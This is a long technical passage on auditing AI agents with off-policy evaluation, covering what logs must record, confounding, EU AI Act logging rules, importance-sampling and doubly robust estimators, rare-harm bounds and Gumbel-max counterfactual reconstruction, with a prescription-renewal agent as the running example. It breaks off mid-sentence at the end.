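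Another risk arises when an operator routes some requests to a cheap model and others to a stronger one. If the assignment is random, the log only needs to record which model answered. But if the cheap model takes over at night, when more of the patients who write in are unwell, the time of day influences both the action and the outcome, and an auditor without timestamps will attribute the difference in outcomes to the model.

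Some agents keep notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. A note that a patient missed two appointments may make the agent more cautious, and the missed appointments may also predict a hospital stay. An auditor will not see the note if the log begins with the current conversation.

Truncation can cause two problems. If the logging software cuts a long conversation that the model received in full, the missing part may confound the comparison. If the model received a shortened conversation but the log holds all of it, there is no confounding, because the log includes everything the model saw. But an auditor who feeds the full conversation back into the model to recover the action probabilities will get the wrong values.

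### What to store

Most current logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026). The paper argues that this is too little for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, where many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Off-policy evaluation needs records of human involvement as well, because a person who changes the action is part of the policy. A usable log holds at least the following:

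| What the log holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input the model received at each step, including instructions, retrieved notes and tool results | The missing text may be a hidden cause |
| Versions of the model and scaffold, sampling settings, and the reason for any routing | Several policies look like one |
| The probability of the chosen action, stored when the agent acted | Errors in reconstructed probabilities bias the estimate |
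| The model's raw output and the action that took effect | The auditor credits the model with an action that a filter or parser substituted |
| Every human approval, edit or refusal, and what the person could see | The person's reasons become a hidden cause |
| The outcome, where the information came from, and how long the follow-up lasted | Unreported harm counts as no harm |
| Every episode, including abandoned ones | The patients who remain may not be typical |

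The last row can matter a lot. Doctronic completed only about a quarter of its renewal requests, so a log of only completed renewals would leave out most of the people who asked for one.

The auditor can partly test whether the logged probabilities match the decisions that were made. Among requests with a logged 5% chance of referral, about 5% should have ended in one. If 12% did, something outside the recorded policy was changing the decisions. A match is weaker evidence that nothing was, because a clinician who blocked as many referrals as she added would leave the total unchanged.

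### When a hidden cause remains

If the logs fail the check for unmeasured confounding, the auditor can still ask how strong the hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. The version that Kallus and Zhou use starts from the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of an action given the recorded information $s$, and limits how far a hidden cause $u$ may shift the odds:

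$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

With $\Gamma=1$ the hidden cause has no influence on the action. With $\Gamma=3$ it can at most triple the odds or cut them to a third. The limit also restricts $1/\pi(a\mid s,u)$, which is the number of patients that one logged patient may stand for, to the range from

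$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big)\quad\text{to}\quad 1+\Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

In the phone-call example the clinician referred 2,600 of the 10,000 patients, and 116 of those went to hospital. Without confounding, each referred patient stands for 3.8 people. With $\Gamma=3$, each may stand for anywhere between 1.9 and 9.5. The lowest estimate of harm gives the 116 the smallest weight, and the highest gives them the largest. The estimate becomes a range:

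| $\Gamma$ | Hospital stays if all are referred | Hospital stays if all get a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% to 6.1% | 4.0% to 5.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% to 11.1% | 3.7% to 6.7% |
| True rate | 2.8% | 5.6% |

With $\Gamma$ set to 1.5, both ranges miss the true values, because the clinician's impression shifted the odds of a referral by a factor of up to 2.8. With $\Gamma$ set to 3, both ranges contain the true values, but they overlap so much that the auditor cannot tell which action is safer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This advice is sound only if $\Gamma$ is realistic, because choosing a smaller $\Gamma$ narrows the range.

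The data do not determine $\Gamma$, so it has to come from knowledge of how people made the decisions. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou mention comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. For example, an auditor might leave the age of the blood test out of the analysis, see how far this shifts the odds of a referral, and ask whether the phone call could plausibly have mattered more. Papers define $\Gamma$ differently, so their values are not interchangeable. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients who have the same record but differ in the hidden cause, which gives the clinician's impression a $\Gamma$ of 4.

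An auditor can also report the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion fails, which statisticians call the design sensitivity, instead of committing to one value. Namkoong and colleagues did this for two sepsis policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. In the simulated data, a hidden cause with a $\Gamma$ of 5 had influenced that first decision. The two policies' ranges began to overlap at 1.75 under a crude method that multiplies or divides the weights by $\Gamma$, but only at 5.6 under the researchers' tighter method. With the tighter method, the conclusion that antibiotics were better therefore held at the level of confounding actually present.

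That result depends on the hidden cause acting at a single known step. Namkoong and colleagues show with a simple example what happens when it acts at every step. Put in terms of harm, a fair coin decides whether a patient will be harmed, and nothing the agent does makes any difference. At each step the agent has two actions, and it takes the first with probability $\sqrt\Gamma/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if harm is coming and $1/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if it is not. Among episodes in which the agent took the first action at all $T$ steps, harmed patients outnumber unharmed ones by a factor of $\Gamma^{T/2}$. With $\Gamma=2$, an auditor who ignores the hidden cause and estimates the harm of always taking the first action would get these results, however large the log:

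| Steps in the episode | Hidden cause acts at one step | Hidden cause acts at every step | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 99.9% | 50% |

How wide a range must be to allow for such errors depends on how many steps the cause can affect. In general, a cause that acts at one step can distort the relative likelihood of outcomes by a factor of at most $\Gamma$, however long the episode. If it can act at every step, the range widens exponentially with the number of steps, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that for any realistic $\Gamma$ it becomes uninformative after more than a handful of steps.

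Narrower ranges require further assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that past actions do not influence the hidden cause. They compare how often each policy visits each state in the long run, so they do not have to multiply an allowance for confounding over all the steps. Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden cause has no memory from one step to the next. In a simple linear model, they find that the bias then grows at most linearly with episode length if the system is stable, but may grow exponentially if it is not. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives a range without $\Gamma$, using assumptions about when the hidden causes act. It also treats causes that persist through an episode as a much harder case than causes that arise independently at each step.

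An auditor can often tell from the agent's software which case applies. A clinician's unlogged approval comes once, at the end of the episode, so a one-step analysis may still give a useful range. Unlogged memory persists and can influence every action, so for a long episode the only real remedy is to start recording it. Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to decide where to investigate further, collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace any of these.

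### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, but those logs may not pass these checks. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention action probabilities or require the model's full input.

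According to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately, but only once they have identified them, so the duty does little to reveal harm that nobody is looking for. Six months may be too short for an audit of harms that develop slowly, since the operator could delete an episode's logs before its outcome is known.

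None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep running an older agent without logs that meet the Act's requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

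## Estimating the average harm of another policy

If the logs pass these checks, the auditor can choose an estimator, a formula that uses logged episodes to estimate the alternative policy's average harm. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the methods into four families. Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes. Value-function methods predict how much harm will follow from each situation. Model-based methods simulate the alternative policy in a learned copy of the environment. Doubly robust methods combine predictions with reweighting.

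### Reweighting the logged episodes

Some logged episodes are typical of what the alternative policy would do, and others would hardly ever occur under it. Importance sampling counts each episode in proportion to how much more likely it is under the alternative policy than under the logged one. The importance weight of episode $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{p_{\pi_A}(\tau_i)}{p_{\pi_L}(\tau_i)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_A(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_L(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

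As we saw earlier, the probability of a trajectory is a part for the agent multiplied by a part for the environment. Patients, drugs and hospitals respond to the action and not to the policy that chose it, so the environment's part is the same above and below the line and cancels. The auditor needs the action probabilities of both policies but no model of how patients react. The estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,$$

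where $R_i$ is the harm in episode $i$. With full coverage it is unbiased, which means that its average over many possible logs is the true value:

$$\sum_\tau p_{\pi_L}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_A}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_L}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_A}(\tau)\,R(\tau)=J(\pi_A).$$

In the renewal logs, each of the 60,000 episodes with a recent blood test has a weight of 1, each of the 2,000 referrals has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and each renewal after an old test has a weight of 0. Patients with a recent test had 600 hospital stays and referred patients had 20, so the weighted total is 600 × 1 + 20 × 20 = 1,000 stays, or 1%.

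Longer episodes give much more uneven weights. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The old policy picks either one half of the time, and the new policy picks the first 60% of the time. Every first action then multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every second action by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. An episode made up only of first actions has a weight of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, and one made up only of second actions has a weight of $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012. Here are five less extreme episodes:

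| First actions, out of 20 | Importance weight | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.05 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0 |

The estimate from these episodes is 5.05/5, a harm rate of 101%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

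This gives 5.05/7.6, or 66%. The estimate is somewhat biased. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's harm, whatever the new policy is. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes how the expected estimate moves from the logged policy's value towards the alternative's as the log grows. An auditor with too little data will therefore tend to underestimate how much the two policies differ in harm.

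The per-decision form uses the fact that later actions cannot affect earlier harm. It weights the harm $r_t$ at step $t$ only by the actions up to that step:

$$\hat J_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_A(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_L(a_k\mid h_k)}\Big]r_t.$$

In the 20-step example, harm at step 5 would have a weight of at most $1.2^5$, about 2.5, instead of 38. But this doesn't lower the maximum weight on harm that appears only at the end, such as a hospital stay weeks after a renewal. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) reports that a combination of the weighted and per-decision forms is considered the most practical choice in this family.

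### How much data the weights leave

The weights determine the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size for the five episodes above is $7.6^2/28.3$, or about 2. For the renewal logs, it is $100{,}000^2/(60{,}000\times1^2+2{,}000\times20^2)$, or about 11,600. The estimate of 1% is therefore roughly as precise as one from 11,600 episodes of the new policy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

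The more the two policies differ, the faster the effective sample size falls. In the 20-step example, it is about 46% of the log on average. If the new policy picked the first action 90% of the time, it would be about one episode in 20,000, so a log of 100,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about five. The auditor might not notice how small it is, because the formula uses only the weights in the log. The largest possible weight would be about 127,000, for a sequence that the old policy produces once in a million episodes. A log of 100,000 episodes would probably not contain that sequence, and the calculated effective sample size would be too high.

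*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies an extreme case in which only episodes that avoid every "reset" carry information about the alternative policy. The errors for different settings fall on nearly the same curve when plotted against the expected number of informative episodes. If no episode is informative, weighted importance sampling divides zero by zero, so the experiments used an arbitrary value instead.

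Some analysts cap large weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), for example, caps them at 50 in its coaching logs and evaluates each turn separately. In ordinary importance sampling, a cap can only lower an estimate of harm.

Marginal importance sampling avoids the long product. As *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines it, the method weights the harm at state $s$ and action $a$ by $d_{\pi_A}(s,a)/d_{\pi_L}(s,a)$, the ratio of how often the two policies visit that state and take that action. Many episodes can reach the same state by different routes, so these weights may vary much less than the products. However, the ratio is harder to obtain because it depends on the environment as well as the policies, and it is still large wherever the logged policy rarely went. If the state has to be the whole conversation so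 far, the method offers no advantage, because only one route leads to each state and the ratio equals the long product.

### Predicting the harm still to come

A value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected harm from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the alternative policy makes every later decision. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks a long prediction into single steps:

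$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\pi_A(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

Fitted Q-evaluation solves this equation by repeated regression. The auditor starts with $Q=0$ everywhere, calculates the expression inside the expectation for every logged step, and fits a function that predicts these values from $s$ and $a$. The auditor then recalculates the values with the new function and fits again. After $k$ rounds, the function accounts for harm up to $k$ steps ahead. The estimate is the average of its predictions over the starting states and the new policy's first actions. The method uses no importance weights, which can become very large, and it can join the beginning of one logged episode to the end of another.

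Its weakness is that the regression may be unable to represent the true function. Jiang and Li point out that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. The usual remedy in machine learning is to compare several fitted functions on held-out data, but van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that this can fail here because the squared error of the one-step predictions includes chance variation in what happens next, and the amount depends on the function being tested.

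In a small example of the problem, half of the patients enter a good state after a renewal and never go to hospital, while the other half enter a bad state and always do. The correct function predicts a risk of 0.5 at the renewal, then 0 or 1. If each prediction is compared with the next one, and the last with the outcome, its squared error is 0.25 at the renewal and 0 afterwards. A function that predicts 0.5 and then 0.25 or 0.75 has an error of 0.0625 at each stage, or 0.125 in total. Choosing the function with the lower error on held-out data would therefore select the second, which is wrong about both groups.

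Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each one-step error by the difference between two candidate functions, without squaring the error, and average the products. For the correct function, chance errors cancel and the average is close to zero whichever other candidate is used. Their method picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case average, after subtracting a penalty that allows for imperfect candidates. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method. But it chooses only among the candidates it is given, so an auditor cannot tell from its choice alone whether any of them is good enough.

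### Running the new policy in a learned model

An auditor can also fit a world model to the logs, as Liu and colleagues did for language-model agents, run the alternative policy in it many times, and average the simulated harm. The estimate has little bias and little noise if the logs thoroughly cover a small number of well-defined states.

In larger problems, small errors accumulate. If 2% of simulated steps send an episode somewhere it would not have gone in reality, a third of 20-step episodes will contain at least one such error. More data does not remove the error when the model has the wrong form. Thomas and Brunskill built a test problem, ModelFail, in which the learned model converges to the wrong environment, and the error of the simulated estimate levelled off above zero as the log grew. In their ModelWin problem, the model quickly becomes correct, and simulation has lower error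 than their weighted doubly robust estimator.

### Correcting a prediction with the logs

Doubly robust estimators start from a prediction for every patient and use reweighted logs to correct it. For a single decision the formula is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(x_i)+w_i\big(R_i-\hat Q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat Q$ is the predicted harm after the logged action and $\hat V$ is the predicted harm under the alternative policy.

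Suppose that, by chance, 300 of the 2,000 referred patients live far from a clinic, instead of the typical 250, and 21 of the 2,000 go to hospital instead of 20. If all 40,000 patients with an old test were referred, the true number of hospital stays would still be 400. The table shows what each method would estimate with a good prediction model, with one that halves every risk, and with a log that wrongly lists the probability of a referral as 10%.

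| | Prediction alone | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good predictions, correct probabilities | 400 | 420 | 397 |
| Halved predictions, correct probabilities | 200 | 420 | 409 |
| Good predictions, wrong probabilities | 400 | 210 | 399 |
| Halved predictions, wrong probabilities | 200 | 210 | 304 |

The doubly robust estimate is close to the truth if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. It doesn't protect against a cause missing from the logs, which can make both wrong, as it did in the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag.

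Jiang and Li extended the formula to many steps by applying it backwards from the end of the episode. With $D_{T+1}=0$ and $\rho_t$ as the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$,

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

and the estimate is the average of $D_1$. It is unbiased if the action probabilities are right and the predictions come from separate episodes. Good predictions remove the noise that comes from the agent's random choices, but the weights still magnify the randomness of the environment. Jiang and Li prove that when the state is the whole history, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than this one with perfect predictions. The loss of precision over long episodes is therefore partly built into the problem, and language-model agents, which act on the whole conversation, are exposed to it.

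Thomas and Brunskill accept a little bias to reduce the noise. Their weighted doubly robust estimator normalises the weights at each step, and in their simulations it had lower error than every other estimator that used importance weights throughout. Their MAGIC method uses weights for the early part of an episode and a learned model for the rest. It blends estimates with different switching points to minimise the expected squared error. This requires an estimate of the model's bias, and by design it underestimates that bias when data are scarce. An auditor with a small effective sample would therefore rely mostly on the model, with little evidence that the model is right.

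### Harm too rare to appear in the log

If no logged episode contains the harm, every $R_i$ is 0 and importance sampling returns zero, whatever the true rate. A value function fitted to those episodes is trained only on zeros, so a doubly robust estimate that uses it is also zero. Suppose the effective sample size is 300. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 ordinary episodes would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 harmed people among 100,000 patients. This bound is approximate, because an effective sample size of 300 is not quite equivalent to 300 ordinary episodes.

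The estimate can mislead even when it is unbiased. If referring all 40,000 patients would cause 10 deaths, the log's 2,000 referrals would include half a death on average. About 61% of such logs would contain no deaths, giving an estimate of 0, and about 30% would contain one, giving an estimate of 20. The estimates average 10 over all possible logs, but an auditor has only one log and will most likely report that nobody would die.

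Estimating rare harms takes a lot of data even without reweighting. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for a four-legged robot. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and a hundred take about 280,000. If reweighting reduced the log to 12% of its size, as it does for the renewal agent, a hundred failures would take about 2.3 million logged episodes.

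With a simulator, researchers can make rare harmful events more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an adversary that learns to produce failures. Their method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods they compared it with. An auditor who has only logs cannot change how often these events occur. One option is to measure a more common warning sign, such as a high potassium reading, but the result then depends on how reliably that sign leads to the harm.

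### Limits that hold with high confidence

An operator deciding whether to deploy a policy may want a lower bound on its average reward as well as a best estimate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calculates a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Standard formulas for such bounds depend on the largest possible value of $w_iR_i$, which can be much larger than any value in the data. In a 20-step version of mountain car, a simulated car that has to rock itself out of a valley, the largest possible value was about $10^{9.4}$, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was 316.

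Their solution is to cap every weighted reward at a threshold $c$. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one. With $Y_i=\min(w_iR_i,c)$, mean $\bar Y$ and standard deviation $s$, the limit

$$J(\pi_A)\;\ge\;\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. They choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and calculate the limit from the rest. In mountain car, where total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the plain estimate was 0.191, the methods gave these 95% lower limits:

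| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Even a method that gives good confidence limits can need a lot of data. In an advertising simulator built from a large company's website data, a new policy raised the average number of clicks per 20-step episode from 0.0765 to 0.086. The method needed 2 million episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was any better.

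The auditor needs an upper limit on harm, but gaps in the logs' coverage can make that limit too low. Thomas and colleagues show that importance sampling underestimates on average if the alternative policy does things the logged policy never did. An underestimate is cautious for a reward but not for a harm score. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving each episode a safety score of 1 minus the harm and calculating a lower limit on the average score, which treats anything the logs do not cover as harmful.

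This caution makes the bound looser. For the renewal logs, the formula applied to the safety score, with $c=20$, shows only that the new policy's rate of hospital stays is below 3.5%, which is too loose to show an improvement on the old policy's 2%. Applying the corresponding upper limit directly to harm gives 1.4%, which does show an improvement, but this limit is valid only if coverage is complete. The auditor can justify using it here because the old agent referred a random 5% of these patients.

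Many analysts use approximate limits instead. Jiang and Li note that strict limits are usually too pessimistic in practice, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that they need too much data for fields such as robotics. Approximate methods include normal approximations and the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the log. Neither is reliable when a few huge weights dominate, because episodes missing from the log are also missing from every resample. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit from the weighted estimator for problems with a single decision.

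### When the average is the wrong summary

Two policies with the same average harm can distribute it very differently. For example, one might keep every patient in hospital for a day, while another keeps one patient in 100 there for 100 days and the rest not at all. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over only the worst episodes. For the worst 10%, it is one day under the first policy and ten days under the second. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) estimates CVaR by running a policy 100 times and averaging the harm in the ten most harmful episodes. It also checks the reward, since a policy can reduce harm by ceasing to do its job. CVaR is useful only if the harm score has degrees, because for a yes-or-no harm rarer than 10%, CVaR over the worst 10% is always ten times the average.

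To estimate it from logs, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, first reconstruct the whole distribution of outcomes under the new policy. In its simplest form, the estimated share of episodes with harm no greater than $x$ is

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{R_i\le x\}.$$

We can calculate CVaR and many other risk measures from this curve, with error bounds that hold for all of them at once and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantees cover single decisions. Tail estimates also use less of the data, since an effective sample of 300 leaves only about 30 episodes in the worst tenth.

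Modelling the whole distribution can also improve estimates of the average. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares a distributional method with ordinary value-function fitting on rewards with occasional extreme values. In 400 trials, all of the distributional method's estimates of the mean fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the ordinary estimates fell outside that range.

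### Comparisons between estimators

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest of the older comparisons. It tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro, and obtained the true values by running each policy 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation did best overall, but it came within 10% of the top performer in only 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone.

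Some findings can help an auditor choose a method. Combined methods had a clear advantage when the data omitted part of the state, while value functions often did better when the environment was random and there was little data. Learned models were among the worst methods in complex environments. In Enduro, with 1,000 steps and few rewards, no value-function or model-based method convincingly beat the average of the logged data, which ignores the new policy. Lengthening the episodes raised the error tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies raised it a hundredfold.

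*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) separately measures the error of each estimate, how well the estimates rank a set of policies, and how much an operator would lose by choosing the policy that looks best. The benchmark withholds the action probabilities because many real systems mix learned and hand-written rules and cannot log these probabilities. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021), results depended on the task. A neural-network value estimate was the most accurate method on a difficult set of simulated-robot tests, but similar estimates were stable but biased on Atari games.

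Newer comparisons still rely heavily on simulated robots. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares a simulation method based on diffusion models with six other estimators on robot tasks of 768 steps, with ten policies per task. Van der Laan and colleagues also use robot benchmarks. The rankings may not apply to the renewal agent, because these tasks have long episodes and largely predictable physics, while the agent has short episodes, unpredictable patients and rare harm.

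*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) evaluates four policies for looking up health insurers' rules. On the same logs, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation agreed on the two worst policies but ranked the two best in opposite orders. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated a score of −0.17 for the policy it ranked first, but that policy's average score was positive when the researchers ran it. For text agents, Voloshin and colleagues suggested dialogue as a medium-length benchmark. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the direct, reweighted and doubly robust estimators to single responses from language models.

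## Reconstructing a single logged episode under another policy

An auditor often wants particular cases, because a clinician can read one patient's chart and judge whether a claim about her is believable, but can't check an average this way. An estimate that the new renewal policy would halve hospital stays doesn't identify which patients would have avoided one. Reading logged episodes one after another is slow, and disagreements between the policies are hard to interpret, because a new policy has to differ from the old one somewhere to improve on it. Oberst and Sontag therefore use the reconstructions to choose which charts the clinician reads.

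### Splitting the average over episodes

In a structural causal model, the policy and the noise $u$ together determine the whole trajectory, and the noise has the same distribution whichever policy runs. Now sort all possible noise values by the trajectory each would have produced under the logged policy. Averaging the alternative policy's harm within each group, and then over the groups in proportion to how common they are, gives its overall average harm. As a difference between the two policies, this is

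$$J(\pi_A)-J(\pi_L)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\pi_L}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{u\mid\tau}\big[R(\tau_A(u))\big]-R(\tau)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the harm in the logged episode and $\tau_A(u)$ is the trajectory that the alternative policy would have produced with the same noise. The expression in the outer brackets is one episode's share of the difference. A subgroup analysis can use only what the log shows before the agent's first action, but this split also uses what happened afterwards, such as the high potassium reading five weeks after the renewal.

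The total does not depend on the noise model, but the shares do. Take 1,000 patients like the one in the first example, with a 10% risk of a hospital stay after a renewal and 6% after a referral:

| Patients, all given a renewal | Noise model A | Noise model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who went to hospital | A referral spares 40 | A referral spares 100 |
| 900 who did not | A referral harms 0 | A referral harms 60 |
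| Net change | 40 fewer stays | 40 fewer stays |

An auditor would look for 60 newly harmed patients among the 900 under model B and none under model A. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the shares still add up, but to the wrong total.

### The largest of log-probability plus noise

Most steps have more than two possible outcomes. The Gumbel-max model that Oberst and Sontag propose covers any number of them by giving each outcome its own random number, $g=-\ln(-\ln v)$, with $v$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. These are Gumbel numbers, and 98% of them lie between −1.5 and 4.6. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, what happens is

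$$Y=\arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i+g_i),$$

the outcome with the largest total. Outcome $i$ then wins with probability exactly $p_i$, so the model can reproduce any table of transition probabilities. To reconstruct one step, the auditor

1. looks up the outcome probabilities $p$ after the logged action and $p'$ after the new one,
2. samples a set of Gumbel numbers for which the logged outcome wins under $p$,
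3. keeps those numbers but replaces $p$ with $p'$, and
4. takes the new largest total as the reconstructed outcome.

Suppose the renewal patient could have stayed well, needed an urgent clinic visit or gone to hospital. The probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% after a renewal, and 70%, 24% and 6% after a referral. She had a renewal and went to hospital. One set of numbers that fits this is:

| Outcome | Noise | Log-probability, renewal | Total | Log-probability, referral | Total |
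|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays well | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.56 | −0.36 | **−0.56** |
| Clinic visit | 0.50 | −1.61 | −1.11 | −1.43 | −0.93 |
| Hospital | 1.90 | −2.30 | **−0.40** | −2.81 | −0.91 |

With this noise, a referral would have kept her well. But if the noise for hospital had been 3.00 instead of 1.90, its totals would have been 0.70 and 0.19, and she would have gone to hospital with or without the referral. Both cases are consistent with the log, so the auditor repeats the sampling many times and reports how often each outcome occurs.

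The simplest way to sample the noise is to draw complete sets and discard those in which any outcome other than the logged one wins. This takes about ten tries for each usable set here, but would take about 10,000 if the logged outcome had a probability of one in 10,000. The winning total has a standard Gumbel distribution whichever outcome wins, so a faster method is to draw that total first, assign it to the logged outcome, and then draw the other totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value. Subtracting the log-probabilities from the totals recovers the noise. Maddison gives short programs for both methods in a blog post, and Oberst and Sontag borrowed some of the code.

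Part of the answer has an exact formula. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, reuse Gumbel noise so that a language model answers reworded questions more consistently. They prove that two draws with the same noise both give outcome $k$ with probability

$$P(Y=k,\,Y'=k)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq k}\max\big(p_i/p_k,\;p'_i/p'_k\big)}.$$

For hospital this is 1/(1 + 11.67 + 4), or 6%. Since 10% of patients go to hospital after a renewal, 60% of those would have gone after a referral too. For 10,000 patients who all had a renewal, the complete reconstruction is:

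| Logged outcome | Well after a referral | Clinic visit | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 6,731 | 269 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Clinic visit | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Hospital | 269 | 131 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 7,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The bottom row matches the referral probabilities, as it must.

All of this requires transition probabilities, which are unreliable if an auditor has few logs. In *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020) study a simulated hospital with few patients and borrow transition probabilities from another with many. For each draw, they choose at random which hospital's probabilities to use when inferring the noise. The treatment policies they learned this way performed up to three times better in the simulation.

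### Why an outcome should need a reason to change

The zeros in the table follow from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ happened under the logged action, then for any other outcome $j$,

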